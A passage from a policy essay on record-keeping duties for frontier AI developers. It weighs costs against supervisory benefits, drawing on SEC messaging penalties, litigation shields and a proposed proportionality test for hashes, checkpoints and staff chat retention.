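Recording duties can also fail when employees use channels their firm doesn't record. US brokerage firms must keep their business communications, but many employees, including senior ones, discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC a $125 million penalty. It acknowledged that its failures had deprived investigators of timely access to evidence, in some instances permanently. In September 2022 another 16 firms agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in total penalties.

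A $125 million penalty would cover the illustrative budget for 14 years. The SEC did not have to prove that the missing messages concealed fraud, since failing to keep them was itself the violation. That makes the rule easy to enforce, but a company can comply only by controlling how thousands of people use their phones, so legislators should hesitate before copying it for AI.

### The objections, and what it costs to answer them

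The strongest objection is that keeping records discourages people from writing candidly. In a US lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents. An engineer who writes that a filter is too weak may create the best evidence against her employer, and the company's lawyers may advise her to phone instead.

A retention duty would leave an examiner better off even if it made staff somewhat less candid. Suppose staff now write down eight of every ten serious concerns, and the company deletes all messages after 90 days. An examiner who arrives a year later finds none of the eight. If the duty frightens staff into writing down only five, she finds five. But the company's managers also see three fewer written warnings when they decide on a release, which could make the release less safe. The duty is worthwhile only if the examiner's gain outweighs this loss.

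Confidentiality rules address part of the problem. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' assessment reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government documents. Journalists and researchers would have to rely on the redacted versions that companies publish. The exemption also would not stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy.

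A limit on the use of records in litigation would go further. US legislators have set such limits for safety analyses while leaving the underlying facts available. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps hospitals' confidential safety analyses out of most lawsuits but doesn't protect patients' original medical records. Parties to a damages suit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

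An AI law could protect the review that staff write after an incident in the same way. The drawback is that injured people would have to pay their own experts to work out what the company's reviewers had already found. Approvals, test results and objections made before a release should stay available to the courts, because otherwise a company that ignored a warning could hide the warning from the people it harmed. The law could still bar employers and plaintiffs from using an objection against the employee who made it. That would have little downside, though the company's lawyers would still worry about the company's own liability.

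Trade secrets and theft are easier to deal with. The best remedy is usually to leave the files with the developer and send only hashes outside. Supervisors can lose data too. Randall reports that a lapse at the SEC involving sensitive data strengthened calls to remove investors' personal details from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and the SEC stopped collecting them in 2026. The head of the American Securities Association, which opposed collecting those details, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information."

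Leaving records with the developer slows examinations and gives the developer more control over what an examiner can do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could stop its yearly auditor from taking notes. An auditor who relies on memory will make mistakes, and nobody could check her reasoning afterwards. The bill is stricter about very large developers' limits on their licensed verifiers. Those limits must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential information. A drafter should apply that standard to limits on every examiner. Where copies are too sensitive to leave the developer's building, the examiner's notes and a copy of each document she relied on could stay there in an encrypted store that the developer can't delete.

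Critics also say that such duties reward paperwork. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that rules designed without regard to technical and institutional limits may be merely cosmetic, or even harmful. A company could fill in every field of a safeguard entry and still make a reckless decision. Examiners can reduce this risk by spending most of their time checking whether the records support the decisions, and by treating small formal errors lightly. The supervisor should also count how often examiners use each field, and drop any that nobody has used in three years unless it exists for rare emergencies. This counting takes much less work than filling in useless fields indefinitely.

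The remaining objection is that record-keeping favours large firms. Guha and colleagues caution that some AI rules could help powerful incumbents and reduce competition. In the illustrative budget, $8.7 million is ten times as large a share for a company at the lower floor as for one at the higher floor. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) pointed out that open-source projects don't fit ordinary ideas of ownership and possession, so it may also be unclear who has to report for them.

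The FRONTIER Act could make this worse, because it adds fine-tuning compute to a model's original training compute without clearly requiring that the same company did both. Under a broad reading, a small firm that fine-tunes a large downloaded model could become a frontier developer and have to publish reports on it. A recording duty should count only the compute that a company used itself or paid someone else to use.

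Tiering the requirements by company size can make the burden more even. The smallest developers above the compute threshold could keep only hashes, a run register, approvals with objections, a list of safeguard changes, and the evaluations behind each release. Only larger companies would also have to keep agents' full activity logs and segments for re-running. With two staff, 20 copies of the weights and $100,000 for witnesses, the reduced set would cost about $0.9 million a year. That is 0.27% of development spending for a company at the large tier's floor, almost the same share as the full budget would be for a company at the very large tier's floor.

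The drawback of tiers based on spending is that spending is an imperfect measure of danger. A company could build a highly capable model cheaply by distilling someone else's, and an examiner would then have only the basic records. The supervisor should therefore be able to move a developer into a higher tier after a serious incident or a worrying evaluation. The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking power is less flexible, because it lets officials raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

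### A proportionality test

A drafter can test any proposed record by asking:

1. Which supervisory decision might turn on it, and how often?
2. What would the duty add to what developers already keep, including the time of people outside the record-keeping team?
3. What damage could the record do through lawsuits, theft or lost candour?
4. Would a narrower version, such as a hash, a sample or a shorter term, answer the same question?

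She then requires the narrowest version that would do the job, if

p × V > C,

where p is the chance in a given year that the record affects a decision, V is the value of getting that decision right, and C is the added yearly cost, including the damage in the third question. She will rarely know p or V. But she can estimate C and then ask whether the values of p and V needed to justify it are believable.

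**Hashes of tested and released models** are clearly reasonable to require. Developers already handle the files, and a high estimate of the added cost is $10,000 a year. Without the hashes, a supervisor who doubts that staff tested the released model may have to order new tests. If those tests cost $500,000, the hashes are worth requiring when the chance of otherwise needing the tests is above 2% a year. A hash reveals almost nothing about the model, and no cheaper record would show whether the released model is the one staff tested.

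Keeping a thousand full checkpoints of every model is clearly less reasonable than keeping 20 copies of the weights and 60 segments of training that can be re-run. For one model, the thousand checkpoints cost about $3.2 million a year more, and the extra money mainly buys a more precise date for when a behaviour appeared during training. If an examiner needed that precision once in ten years, it would have to be worth about $32 million on that occasion to justify the cost. The additional copies would also need protection from theft.

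**Staff chat messages about safety** are the contested case. After an incident, they may be the only evidence of what people knew beforehand. If 5,000 employees each send 100 one-kilobyte messages every working day, a year's 125 million messages fill about 125 gigabytes, which costs about $30 a year to store. But if a lawsuit required lawyers to review 1% of those messages at $1 each, the review would cost $1.25 million. Staff also use chat for gossip, health problems and half-formed ideas, and they will probably write less if they know that an examiner may read everything.

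A duty to keep every message on every device would repeat the brokerage firms' problem. Without any duty, a company could delete its warnings every month. A middle version would cover only the company's own channels for discussing releases and safeguards, keep those messages for 18 months, and let an examiner read them only after an incident or a specific complaint. The law should define the duty by channel rather than by subject. Otherwise staff would have to decide whether each message is "about safety", and some would deliberately mislabel them.

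Some people would still move sensitive conversations to their own phones. The law need not punish every such message, but an approval given by text should have no effect until someone enters it in the official record, along with any objections. The company then has a reason to record the decision, and its staff can still discuss it privately.

This version seems worth requiring, though the case for it is less certain than the case for the hashes. Its main drawback is lost candour, which a supervisor could try to measure. Before the duty starts, an outside researcher could ask staff anonymously how many serious concerns they had raised in the past year, and how many of those they had put in writing. The researcher could repeat the survey a year later. If the written share fell from 80% to 75%, the duty would probably still be worthwhile, but a fall to 30% would be a good reason to narrow it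 further or drop it.
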